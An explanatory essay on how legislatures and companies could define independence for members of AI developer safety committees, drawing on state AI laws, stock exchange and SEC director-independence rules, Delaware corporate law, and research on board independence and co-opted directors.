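# Defining independence for members of AI developer safety committees

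## What a safety committee member must be independent of

A safety committee at an AI developer is a small group that reviews the company's most powerful models before release and may delay or stop a release. Its members read test results, such as how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. They also question the staff who produced the results and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The committee is of little use unless its members can refuse people who badly want them to agree. A legislature that wanted to require such a committee would therefore have to define whom its members must be independent of and how independent they must be.

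### Boards, committees and trusts

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, who form the board. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, while the chief executive and other managers run the company day to day. Most boards delegate parts of their job to committees of a few directors each, such as the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. A safety committee may be one of these board committees, or it may be outside the company and belong to a nonprofit that controls it, as OpenAI's does.

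A trustee holds property or a power for somebody else's benefit, or for a purpose, and may not use it for personal gain. At Anthropic, a trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Here, "overseer" means anyone who serves on a safety committee or on a trust that chooses the committee's members.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. These for-profit companies have ordinary shareholders, but their directors must balance the shareholders' interests against those of the people the company affects and against a stated public benefit, as Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). This structure legally allows a director to hold back a profitable model, but whether a director does so depends on the person and what they stand to lose.

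### The parties to a release decision

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model on Monday. Its testers report that in 4 of 200 attempts, the model gave real help with one step in making a dangerous virus, even with all its safeguards on. The developer's safety rules do not settle whether 4 in 200 is too many. Fixing the weakness and testing again would take six weeks, and a competitor will launch a similar model in two weeks.

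Management wants to launch on Monday. The chief executive has promised customers the launch, and several managers' bonuses depend on it. The founders may or may not agree. Some founders care more about the company's mission than about its next quarter, but they have votes and reputations at stake and may not like an outsider overruling them. Investors, and employees who own shares, lose money if customers move to the competitor during the six-week delay. A business partner, such as a cloud company that rents out the computers and resells the model, has already sold access to its own clients.

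Other parties may push a member the opposite way. A rival developer gains from any delay, and would learn a lot from the test results that committee members read. A foundation that funds a member's university laboratory may believe that companies should build such models more slowly or not at all, and the member needs the foundation to renew the grant. The government may want the model immediately for its own agencies, or may want a company it has quarreled with to be publicly embarrassed. Governments do take sides on how much to restrain developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois enacted its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws of this kind.

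A definition that looks only at the developer's money therefore covers ties that favor release but misses those that favor delay. A legislature might choose that imbalance because a wrongful release may kill people, while a wrongful delay mostly wastes money and time. Still, if a rival or a donor could predict a member's vote, that member is not really judging the 4 in 200 either, and the company would have a fair excuse for contesting that member's verdict.

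OpenAI's history gives some idea of how hard these parties can push. Its board had full legal power over the chief executive, Sam Altman, and dismissed him on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were on their way out. This is imperfect evidence about safety decisions, since Stokel-Walker also reports that an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about safety.

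### Before, during and after the seat

Most people think first of a candidate's ties at the time of appointment, such as shares in the developer, a consulting contract, or a job there in the previous year. A statute can disqualify candidates with these ties, often using a look-back period, which is the number of years before appointment in which a past tie still counts. These rules are the easiest to write and check because they concern events that have already happened.

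A member with no prior ties to the company can still become dependent on it once appointed. If the chief executive can dismiss members at will, or decides privately who gets a second term, a member considering whether to vote for a six-week delay knows that the vote may lose them their seat. Look-back periods don't prevent this because they only cover past ties. Fixed terms, pay that does not depend on the company's performance, and a rule that members can be removed only for cause, meaning stated reasons such as misconduct or incapacity, make members secure in office.

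Members must also be independent of the developer as a possible future employer. A member who hopes for a senior post there next year has a reason to be agreeable this year, even though no money has changed hands and a disclosure form would show nothing. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a required wait between leaving the committee and joining the company. However, this makes the seat less attractive to people in mid-career, who may well have the most current knowledge.

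### Bright-line tests and catch-all standards

Lawmakers can write any of these rules as a bright-line test or a catch-all standard. A bright-line test disqualifies anyone who meets a stated factual condition, such as having received more than $100,000 from the developer in the past three years. A catch-all standard sets a general requirement, such as "no material relationship with the developer", and someone has to judge case by case whether a person meets it.

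Bright-line rules are easy to apply. A candidate or a regulator can check the $100,000 rule against old bank statements. But a developer can evade the rule by paying $99,000, paying the candidate's spouse, sending the fee through a subsidiary, or waiting three years and a day. More drafting can close some of these gaps. The state AI laws, for instance, include the revenue of a developer's affiliates (companies under common control) when they test whether the developer is large enough to regulate, so that it cannot escape by splitting itself up. A payment test could count payments from affiliates in the same way. Each such fix, though, only stops a form of evasion that somebody has already thought of. A bright-line rule also makes clear mistakes about who is independent. It may exclude a researcher who resigned from the developer two years ago in protest at its safety practices, and admit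 a close friend of the chief executive.

A catch-all standard can cover the friend, but it is less certain. A careful candidate may decline the seat because nobody can say whether a conference fee or a co-authored paper is material, and the company cannot be sure that a committee's decision will stand if someone later challenges a member's right to vote. It also matters who applies the standard. If the developer's own board does, it decides whether members are independent of it, even though they may have to resist it.

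Stock exchange rules for company directors list specific ties that disqualify a person, and add a general standard to cover ties the list doesn't foresee. A person who passes all the written tests is formally independent, but may still not act independently in committee meetings.

### What the AI statutes say about membership

As of December 2026, no enacted law in the United States or the European Union specifies who may sit on an AI developer's safety committee. The three American state laws on frontier developers do not require a developer to have such a committee.

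Those laws are California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027; and Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, though its main duties don't begin until 2028. All three apply most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each requires such a developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk (roughly, a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage). Each has the same brief item on who decides inside the company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "instituting internal governance practices to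 ensure implementation of these processes". Either a committee of outside scientists or a single vice president would apparently satisfy that item.

California chose not to address independence. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the replacement as "very light-touch". The committee listed the removal of a planned independent audit requirement among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Yet the same bill shows that the legislature can specify seats in detail. It creates a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster: four members from universities and national laboratories, three from labor organizations, three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, and four technology experts. Three authorities appoint them. The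 clause is meant to secure independence by balancing constituencies and dividing the power to appoint, and it doesn't list disqualifying ties. A statute on safety committees could use the same approach, alone or combined with such a list.

A New York disclosure rule would help anyone applying an investor test. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January requires a privately held large developer to disclose everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the bill as part of the law. A publicly traded developer need list only holders of 50% or more, so the filing of a company such as Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, may name nobody. The bill also lets a state office write further reporting rules. That power might cover publishing committee members' names and interests,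 but it is unlikely to cover deciding who may serve.

Illinois requires yearly outside audits from 2028 and forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer, but it has no similar rule for the developer's own overseers. The closest provision covers warnings that staff submit through the anonymous internal channel. These must go to officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not to any officer or director they accuse. This resembles a narrow form of recusal, in which a person with a conflict steps out of a single matter but keeps their seat.

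A developer can still bind itself through its published framework. Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that SB 53 makes the commitments in a framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer wrote into its framework that no member of its safety committee may own its shares, the state could enforce that rule. But the developer would have chosen the rule, and could drop it by publishing a new version with a justification within 30 days. Similarly, the OpenAI committee's express authority to halt a release comes from an agreement with California's attorney general, not from a statute.

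In the EU, developers may show compliance with the AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code has signatories assign risk oversight to the management body in its supervisory role "or another independent body, such as a council or board". A developer's existing board can therefore fill the role. The Code also expects risk management staff to be independent, according to Kodama and Chen, but they are employees rather than overseers. South Korea's AI law encourages but does not require companies to set up ethics committees, as CSET notes in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

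China comes closest to a membership rule. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) require any organization whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical areas to have an ethics committee of at least seven people. The committee must include technical peers, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, people of different genders, and some members from other organizations. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years and must recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest. A decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present, so three dissenters in a full meeting of seven can block approval. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, new measures from April 2026 apply the same composition rules to AI companies and let the committee reject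 a project or suspend it later.

These committees review research and development projects, a wider task than approving a release. The articles on membership set no test for shareholdings or past employment, most members can be the company's own staff, and the company provides the committee's money and offices. For the riskiest projects, the government convenes a second panel of at least five experts and excludes members of the original committee. This makes the panel more independent of the company, but the government of the day chooses the panelists, and an overseer may need independence from the government too.

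### The shortage of unconnected experts

Independence is harder to secure because few people who understand frontier models have never dealt with the companies that make them. To assess a model properly, an outside evaluator may need access to its internal workings, a version with most safeguards removed, documentation that can extend to the training data, and at least 20 business days, according to Kodama and Chen's summary of the EU Code. Only the developer can grant these things, so people who can judge such models have mostly learned to do it as employees, as paid testers, or as outsiders given access on the company's terms. Many of the rest work at universities and nonprofits that depend on a few donors, some of whom have also invested in the developers.

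In their opening statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU Code call themselves "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking". Few would object to that description, but a statute would have to specify how recent the industry experience may be and whether the person may still hold shares from it.

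Someone on the committee has to decide whether 4 successes in 200 test attempts indicate a real danger or a quirk of the test. A person who has run such tests at a developer can form their own view, but a retired judge with no ties to the industry would probably have to ask the company's staff, and so would depend on management for the answer.

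## How the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq define an independent director

A legislature deciding who may sit on a safety committee can borrow from the rules for company directors. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq, where nearly all large American companies list their shares, normally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent. The exchanges also reserve some tasks for independent directors, such as overseeing the accounts and setting the chief executive's pay. Neither exchange requires a safety committee, so their definitions would apply to such a committee only if a statute or a developer adopted them.

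The NYSE defines an independent director in Section 303A.02 of its Listed Company Manual and the official commentary on it (NYSE 2026), and Nasdaq does so in Rule 5605(a)(2). Both definitions set bright-line tests, most with a three-year look-back period, and add a catch-all standard that the company's own board applies. Both also treat a company's parent and subsidiaries as part of the company, so a fee paid through a subsidiary counts.

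### Employment, fees and family

A director fails the employment test if they work for the company or did so in the past three years, whatever their rank, so even a junior engineer who left two years ago fails. A relative's job counts only if the relative is, or was in the past three years, an executive officer, meaning one of the few people who set company policy. A director married to a researcher who trains the developer's models therefore passes, even if most of the household's income comes from the developer. Both exchanges disregard past service as interim chief executive, but Nasdaq does so only if it lasted no more than a year.

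The compensation test disqualifies a director who received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve-month period within the past three years. A consultant who charged $9,000 a month for all three years passes, despite earning $324,000 in total, while one who earned $125,000 for a single project two years ago fails. Money paid to a close relative also counts, except wages for a job below executive officer. Fees for serving on the board and its committees do not count, so a safety committee member could depend on the committee fee for most of their income and still pass.

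Directors also do not qualify as independent if they are partners in the company's audit firm or worked on the company's audit in the past three years. The NYSE also excludes the firm's current employees. Someone with these ties would be overseeing accounts that they or their colleagues had checked. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to an audit firm is an outside organization that tests models before release. The exchanges have no specific rule for such an organization, so its head could sit on the developer's safety committee and judge the organization's own results if its fees stayed within the general limit on payments.

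Another test concerns executives who set each other's pay. If the developer's finance chief sits on the committee that decides pay at a drug company, the drug company's chief executive cannot count as an independent director of the developer, because the chief executive has a reason to keep the finance chief happy. Lawyers call this a compensation committee interlock, and it disqualifies a director for three years, even if the developer has paid the drug company nothing. A statute on safety committees could extend the idea to, for example, a member whose research grant depends on a panel that includes one of the developer's executives.

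The exchanges define family, in almost the same words, as a director's spouse, parents, children, siblings and corresponding in-laws, plus anyone else who shares the director's home, apart from domestic employees. Cousins, close friends and unmarried partners do not count unless they live with the director. The NYSE lets a company disregard a former spouse as soon as the divorce is final.

### Payments between companies

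Many directors have senior jobs at companies that do business with the one they oversee. Under the NYSE rule, a director is not independent if they currently work for a company whose payments to or from the listed company exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2% of that other company's revenue in any of the past three fiscal years. Nasdaq's limit is the greater of $200,000 or 5% of the revenue of whichever company received the money. Its test covers partners, controlling shareholders and executive officers of the other business, but not ordinary employees.

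For example, a director of a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue might also run a company with $50 billion in revenue that buys $300 million of model access from the developer each year. The director would pass both exchanges' tests. The NYSE limit is 2% of the revenue of the "other company", here the customer, which is $1 billion. The Nasdaq limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue, here the developer's, which is $3 billion, so the purchases could increase tenfold without the director failing Nasdaq's test.

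Other business partners of the same developer get different results:

| The director runs | Yearly payment | NYSE limit and result | Nasdaq limit and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer with $50 billion in revenue | $300 million to the developer | $1 billion: passes | $3 billion: passes |
| A customer with $10 billion in revenue | $300 million to the developer | $200 million: fails | $3 billion: passes |
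| A cloud supplier with $300 billion in revenue | $10 billion from the developer | $6 billion: fails | $15 billion: passes |
| A model-testing firm with $3 million in revenue | $900,000 from the developer | $1 million: passes | $200,000: fails |

The head of the testing firm is probably the most dependent of the four, since the firm gets 30% of its income from the developer. That person still passes the NYSE's test because the payments don't exceed its $1 million floor. Nasdaq's test disqualifies that person, but not the one from a supplier that receives $10 billion. For customers, the amount paid may also be a poor guide to what is at stake. A company that has built its main product on the developer's models may badly want the next one released, even if it spends only 0.6% of its revenue on them.

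The NYSE test covers only the director's current employer, so an executive who resigned from a customer last week passes even if the customer's payments fall within the three-year period. The test also excludes donations to tax-exempt organizations. A company must disclose large gifts to a charity that one of its independent directors runs, but the gifts don't disqualify the director. Nasdaq treats most such gifts as payments.

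A flat limit on payments in either direction, such as $1 million, would be simpler. It would also exclude executives of most large companies, since those companies tend to buy AI services, and the developer would lose candidates who know how to run a large organization. That loss may be acceptable for a committee of three to seven people.

### The board's own finding

Both exchanges require the board to judge a director's independence, even if the director passes every bright-line test. Under the NYSE rule, the board must affirmatively determine that the director has "no material relationship with the listed company", either directly or through an organization that deals with it. NYSE commentary lists banking, consulting, charitable and family ties among those a board should consider. Nasdaq excludes anyone with a relationship that, in the board's opinion, would interfere with independent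 judgment.

The board could therefore still reject the director whose company spends $300 million a year with the developer. It would have to consider how much the contract matters to both the director and the director's company. Securities rules require the developer to name its independent directors each year and describe the types of relationship the board considered. Shareholders may learn that the board considered a customer contract, but not necessarily how large it was.

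The chief executive and founders may be among the directors deciding whether the safety committee members who can block their product are independent. A statute could keep the catch-all standard but have someone else, such as a regulator, decide based on facts the board supplies.

### The stricter rule for audit committees

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set a tougher standard for audit committees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, put that standard into effect through Rule 10A-3. The rule, published in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, bars audit committee members from accepting "any consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. The ban has no minimum amount,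 so a researcher who currently earns $5,000 a year for testing the developer's models would fail the audit committee test, even though that is far below the exchanges' $120,000 limit.

The ban also covers fees accepted by a spouse or a child living at home. It probably covers a spouse's salary too, which would bar the director married to the developer's researcher. Fees paid to a firm in which the member is a partner or executive also count if the firm gives the company legal, accounting, consulting, investment banking or financial advice. The rule does not cover other commercial dealings. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* explains that the rule has no look-back period because the SEC left past ties to the exchanges. A member whose $2 million consulting contract ended yesterday would therefore satisfy Rule 10A-3 but fail the exchange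 tests, which audit committee members must also pass. A statute that copied only Rule 10A-3, which looks stricter, would let this consultant in.

Rule 10A-3 also bars affiliates, meaning people who control the company, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. A person is treated as not controlling the company if they own no more than 10% of any class of its voting shares and are not an executive officer. Someone who owns more counts as controlling it only if they have the power to direct management.

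Two of the rule's provisions would suit a safety committee. If a member loses their independence for reasons beyond their control, e.g. because the developer buys the firm that employs their spouse, the exchange may let them stay until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever comes first. The rule also lets the audit committee hire its own advisers and requires the company to provide the funding the committee considers appropriate to pay them. With the same power, a safety committee could pay outside scientists to explain test results to a member such as a retired judge, who would then not have to rely on the developer's staff.

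For the first 90 days after a company lists, all but one of its audit committee's members may lack independence, and a minority may lack it for up to a year. This allowance would suit a safety committee less well, because an AI developer could release several models in that time.

### Independence from management, on behalf of shareholders

These tests exist to protect investors. In a notice that the SEC published in 2003, the NYSE described its present standards, then still proposals, as "aimed at helping to restore investor confidence". Managers run a company with other people's money and may overpay themselves, hide losses or buy businesses for prestige. Shareholders are too numerous and scattered to watch managers closely, so independent directors do it for them. Researchers have produced a good deal of evidence on whether such directors restrain managers.

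Given that purpose, a director who owns many shares seems well placed to oversee management, because waste and fraud cost them money too. The NYSE says that owning even a significant amount of stock does not by itself prevent a director from being independent, since "the concern is independence from management". Nasdaq takes the same view in its guidance.

Shareholders and managers usually want the same thing when a company decides whether to release a model. Anthropic began trading as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). At that value, a director with 0.1% of the shares would hold $1.5 billion. If a six-week delay took 2% off the share price, the director would lose $30 million by voting for it. Both exchanges would let a board call this director independent, but they would not let it call a biologist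 independent if the company had paid the biologist $121,000 for advice on pathogens two years earlier, even though the biologist would lose nothing from the delay.

Someone who plans to hold shares for twenty years may worry more than a manager with an annual bonus about a disaster caused by a model, which would bring lawsuits and perhaps a ban. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, while people killed or injured by a pathogen may have invested nothing. An owner deciding whether 4 dangerous answers in 200 are too many therefore has a financial reason to accept more risk than those people would.

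The exchange rules also do little to exclude outsiders who might favor delay. An executive of a rival developer passes the bright-line tests because the company under review neither employs nor pays them, though the board might still object and competition law might forbid the appointment. The tests on employment, fees and family remain useful for a safety committee because it must be able to refuse managers, among others. A statute would have to add tests for shareholders, rivals and donors.

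### Controlled companies, and Anthropic's use of the exemption

Both exchanges relax their requirements for controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the voting power to elect directors. These companies don't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and nominations, but their audit committees must still meet the usual standard. The reasoning is that a majority holder can choose the board and watch the managers itself, so it needs independent directors less than scattered shareholders do.

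Anthropic is a controlled company for an unusual reason. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that elects a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Before the listing, the trust's four seats made up about 57% of the board, though one was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops. The seven founders hold another special class with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, by Reuters reporters, attributes the controlled-company status to the trust's power over the board.

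Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. She is the company's president and board chair, and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. As a current employee, she could not count as independent under either exchange's rules.

The exemption is meant for dominant owners who protect their own investment. The trust's stock carries no right to profits, and Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The arrangement was intended to make the board more independent, but it has freed the company from a rule on independence. The practical effect may be modest, because the trust elects its own directors and an executive on the nominating committee would mainly influence the choice of the others. But nominating committees commonly also advise on who sits on the board's other committees, which at Anthropic include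 the safety and risk committee.

A statute that required developers to follow their exchange's independence rules would therefore require little of Anthropic beyond its audit committee, and nothing of a developer whose shares aren't listed. The exemption removes the duty to have independent directors but doesn't change the definition of independence. A legislature could instead write the tests into the statute and apply them to each member of the safety committee, regardless of who controls the company.

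### Delaware's presumption

Passing the exchange tests now has a further consequence in Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), signed in March 2025, changed the law on deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest. It created procedures, called safe harbors, that protect such deals from most legal challenges. One is approval by disinterested directors.

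The bill also made it easier to show that a director is disinterested. If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, section 144 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal to which they are not a party. A challenger can rebut this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. The fact that an interested person nominated or elected the director is not, by itself, evidence that the director is interested.

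Shareholders challenged the law almost immediately. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*, the Delaware Supreme Court had to decide in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* whether the safe harbors unconstitutionally took power away from the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and whether the law unconstitutionally eliminated claims that had already arisen. On February 27, 2026, it answered no to both questions. The decision was unanimous, according to the blog post *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026).

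The Court of Chancery first interpreted the presumption on June 15, 2026, in *Ayers v. Foley*, which Gibson Dunn (2026) summarizes. A shareholder who wants to sue directors on the company's behalf must normally ask the board to bring the case first, unless too many directors have conflicts of interest for the board to consider the request fairly. The court used the new presumption to decide whether the shareholder had to ask, even though that question is separate from the safe harbors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor* concludes that challengers must now meet a materially higher standard at the start of a case.

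Releasing a model is not usually a deal with a director or controlling shareholder, so the safe harbors will seldom matter to a safety committee. *Ayers* could matter more, because if shareholders sued directors for ignoring alarming test results, directors who met the exchange criteria might well start with the presumption in their favor. Their own shares would hardly count against them, because the statute's definition of a material interest excludes benefits that go to stockholders generally. A legislature could state in its own law that meeting the exchange criteria creates no presumption that a safety committee member is independent.

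When a deal involves a controlling shareholder, SB 21 requires the board to apply the exchange's criteria a second time, as if that shareholder were the company. A director who worked for the controlling shareholder last year then fails, even if they have never worked for the company. A statute on safety committees could still borrow this approach and apply one list of ties to the developer, its largest investors, its cloud supplier and its rivals.

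## Whether formally independent directors restrain management

American companies have had independent directors long enough for economists to measure their effect. In most studies, economists test either whether companies with more independent directors earn more, or whether their boards are quicker to dismiss a failing chief executive and slower to raise the chief executive's pay. AI safety committees are too few and too new for such statistics, so anyone drafting a definition of independence for them has to reason from ordinary companies and from banks, whose mistakes, like those of AI developers, can hurt people who own no shares in them.

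### Independence and long-run profits

In *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (1998) reported the first large long-term study of the subject. They scored the boards of 934 of the largest American companies, as they stood in early 1991, by subtracting the share of insiders from the share of independent directors. A board of ten with six independent directors, two managers and two outsiders with business ties to the company would score 0.4. They then compared the scores with the companies' performance from 1985 to 1995. Companies with more independent boards did no better than the rest. Less profitable companies tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped.

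A comparison like this provides little evidence about cause. If companies in trouble appoint independent directors, those directors will cluster at weak companies even if they do some good there. Still, a large and general benefit would probably have shown up in a sample of this size. Enron also collapsed even though eleven of its fourteen directors counted as independent.

### What happened when the rules changed

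A better test would use companies that added independent directors for reasons unrelated to their performance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the exchange rules that followed came close to providing such a test. Many companies already had the independent boards and audit committees that these reforms required, and the rest had to change.

Researchers can compare how the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose profits rose by one percentage point at companies that already complied and by three points at companies that had to change their boards. Researchers assume that one point of the rise would have happened anyway, perhaps because the economy was recovering, and attribute the other two to the new directors. The method works only if profits in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

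In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) also used the reforms, and found that adding outside directors improved a company's performance when outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened it when they couldn't. They measured how easily outsiders could learn about a company by how many stock analysts followed it, how far the analysts' profit forecasts disagreed, and how wrong the forecasts were.

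Duchin and colleagues' 2007 draft, which covers 2,897 companies, estimates the effect of raising the share of outside directors by ten percentage points, or one more outsider on a board of ten. Between 2000 and 2005, this raised the yearly return on assets by 2.9 points at the companies that were easiest to understand and lowered it by 3.9 points at the hardest. These effects are large, since the average return was about 15%, but they roughly cancel out across all companies, which might explain why Bhagat and Black found no effect. The draft also estimates that the extra outsider raised five-year stock returns by 88% at the easiest companies. That is hard to attribute to one director, so I would trust the direction of these results more than their size.

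A frontier developer followed by dozens of analysts might well count as easy for outsiders to understand on these measures, but analysts forecast earnings and don't see the technical records of safety tests. An outsider needs those records to decide whether 4 dangerous answers in 200 are too many. If the finding carries over at all, it suggests that a statute that adds outsiders should also give them the raw test results, direct access to the testers and money for their own advisers.

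Other work on the same reforms is less favorable to independence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes companies that complied without replacing any directors, because the new definition let them relabel some existing directors as independent. Companies that had to replace directors then performed worse than those that only relabeled them. The post's explanation is that insiders know the business and newcomers need time to learn it. But *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013) found that independence was associated with worse operating performance before 2002 and better performance afterwards. The effect on performance remains disputed. For a drafter, the relabeling may matter more, since it shows that a company can satisfy a new definition without changing who sits on its board.

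### Who chooses the directors

A board's readiness to dismiss the chief executive is a more direct test of its independence from management than profit is. Guo and Masulis (2013), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, followed 1,231 listed companies from 1996 to 2009. Before the reforms, companies without an independent majority were only 1.5 percentage points more likely to dismiss their chief executive when their stock performance was at the 25th percentile of the sample than when it was at the 75th. After the reforms, this gap grew by 2.4 points more at these companies than at similar ones that had complied all along, which would mean about 24 extra dismissals among a thousand companies with that drop in performance.

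Guo and Masulis also separated the effect of the board from that of its nominating committee, which picks candidates for the board. This was possible because many companies already had an independent majority on the board but let the chief executive or other insiders sit on the committee. Making the committee fully independent had an effect of about 2 points, and some effect remained even where the board already had an independent majority. The effect was stronger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Independent audit and pay committees made no significant difference to dismissals, though neither committee is responsible for deciding on them.

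The companies that had to change were smaller than the rest, and their stock prices swung more. Guo and Masulis matched each one with compliant companies in the same industry that had looked about equally likely to break the new rules. They could not match on unrecorded traits, such as how domineering the chief executive was. The result is still fairly strong evidence that the people who choose directors affect how those directors behave. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* also found that companies appointed fewer independent directors when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or no such committee existed. Both findings count against letting any manager help choose a safety committee.

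A director can meet every stock exchange test of independence and still owe the seat to the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. In their sample of about 1,500 large and mid-sized American companies between 1996 and 2010, 69% of directors on the average board were independent and 47% were co-opted. About half of the independent directors were therefore co-opted.

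Coles and colleagues found that when a board had about three more co-opted directors per ten seats than average, the link between poor stock returns and the chief executive's dismissal was almost two-thirds weaker. Chief executives with such boards were also paid more, though their pay did not depend more on results. Once the researchers accounted for co-option, the share of independent directors did little to explain dismissals or pay.

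The measure of dismissal is crude because it counts every chief executive who left before the age of 60, including any who left for a better job. Oddly, the regressions also show that at ordinary levels of stock performance, more co-option went with more departures, perhaps because co-opted directors accumulate until the year a chief executive leaves. To better test whether co-option was the cause, Coles and colleagues also used the 2002 reforms, and the results mostly held. Companies that had to add independent directors added them under the sitting chief executive, so the law raised co-option for reasons unrelated to performance.

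This can be reconciled with Guo and Masulis, who found that the same reforms made boards tougher. They measured the effect of the required changes as a whole, while Coles and colleagues tried to separate the effect of co-option from that of independence. A new independent director may be tougher than the insider they replaced, yet softer than an independent director who helped to hire the chief executive. That explanation fits both papers, although neither proves it.

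Co-option has become more common since 2002, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025). *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links it to more innovation and theorizes that managers take more risks when they are less likely to lose their jobs for failing. At an AI developer, those risks could include a hasty release. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt clawbacks, which let a company recover pay from its executives. The pattern was stronger when a co-opted director sat on the pay committee, so a single seat on a small committee may matter.

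A statute could not simply copy the date test. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding, so every outside director there counts as co-opted under that test, including those the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected. The date of appointment is only a proxy for the chief executive's influence over who is appointed. A legislature can address that influence directly by having someone else make the appointments.

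### Friends, admirers and favored charities

Stock exchange tests of independence cover money, jobs and close relatives. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) also considered social ties between directors and the chief executive. In their sample, 87% of boards were independent by the usual tests, but only 62% were still independent when social ties were included. The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less, tied the pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to dismiss them after poor results.

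The link between friendly boards and high chief executive pay is a correlation, and a forceful chief executive might cause both. Friendship can also improve a board's advice, because, as *External Networking* notes, a chief executive may share more with friendly directors. A safety committee needs this benefit less if the law entitles it to the developer's records. However, a bright-line test for friendship would be hard to write. A rule against having attended the same university would exclude much of the machine learning field in some cities, yet allow a candidate who plays tennis with the chief executive every week. A catch-all standard suits social ties better, combined with a duty on candidates to disclose them.

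Some directors favor management without having any tie to the company, because they already think well of it. This is usually hard to study because few people put their opinion of a company on record before joining its board, but stock analysts do. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2008), in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, studied analysts who later became directors of companies they had covered. Of these analysts' recommendations, 82.0% were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% for other analysts. They were also relatively poor at their jobs, which makes it less likely that the companies hired them for their insight. After the appointments, the companies performed poorly and did more to make their reported earnings look better.

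Analysts who become directors are a small and unusual group, and a company already planning to make its earnings look better might look for a friendly one. The appointments may therefore be more a symptom of bad management than a cause of it. But the selection of friendly analysts is well documented, and AI developers could easily select researchers the same way, because researchers publish papers, give interviews and post their opinions daily. A law that disqualified people for their opinions would be unfair and easy to abuse. The law could instead require whoever appoints a member to publish the candidate's past statements about the developer, and bar the developer from drawing up the list of candidates.

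Donations can also tie directors to management, but the New York Stock Exchange's payment test leaves them out. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* found that chief executives received more excess pay when their companies gave to charities connected with members of the pay committee. An AI developer could create a similar tie by giving to a safety committee member's university department. The member would not personally receive the money, but their students and colleagues may depend on it.

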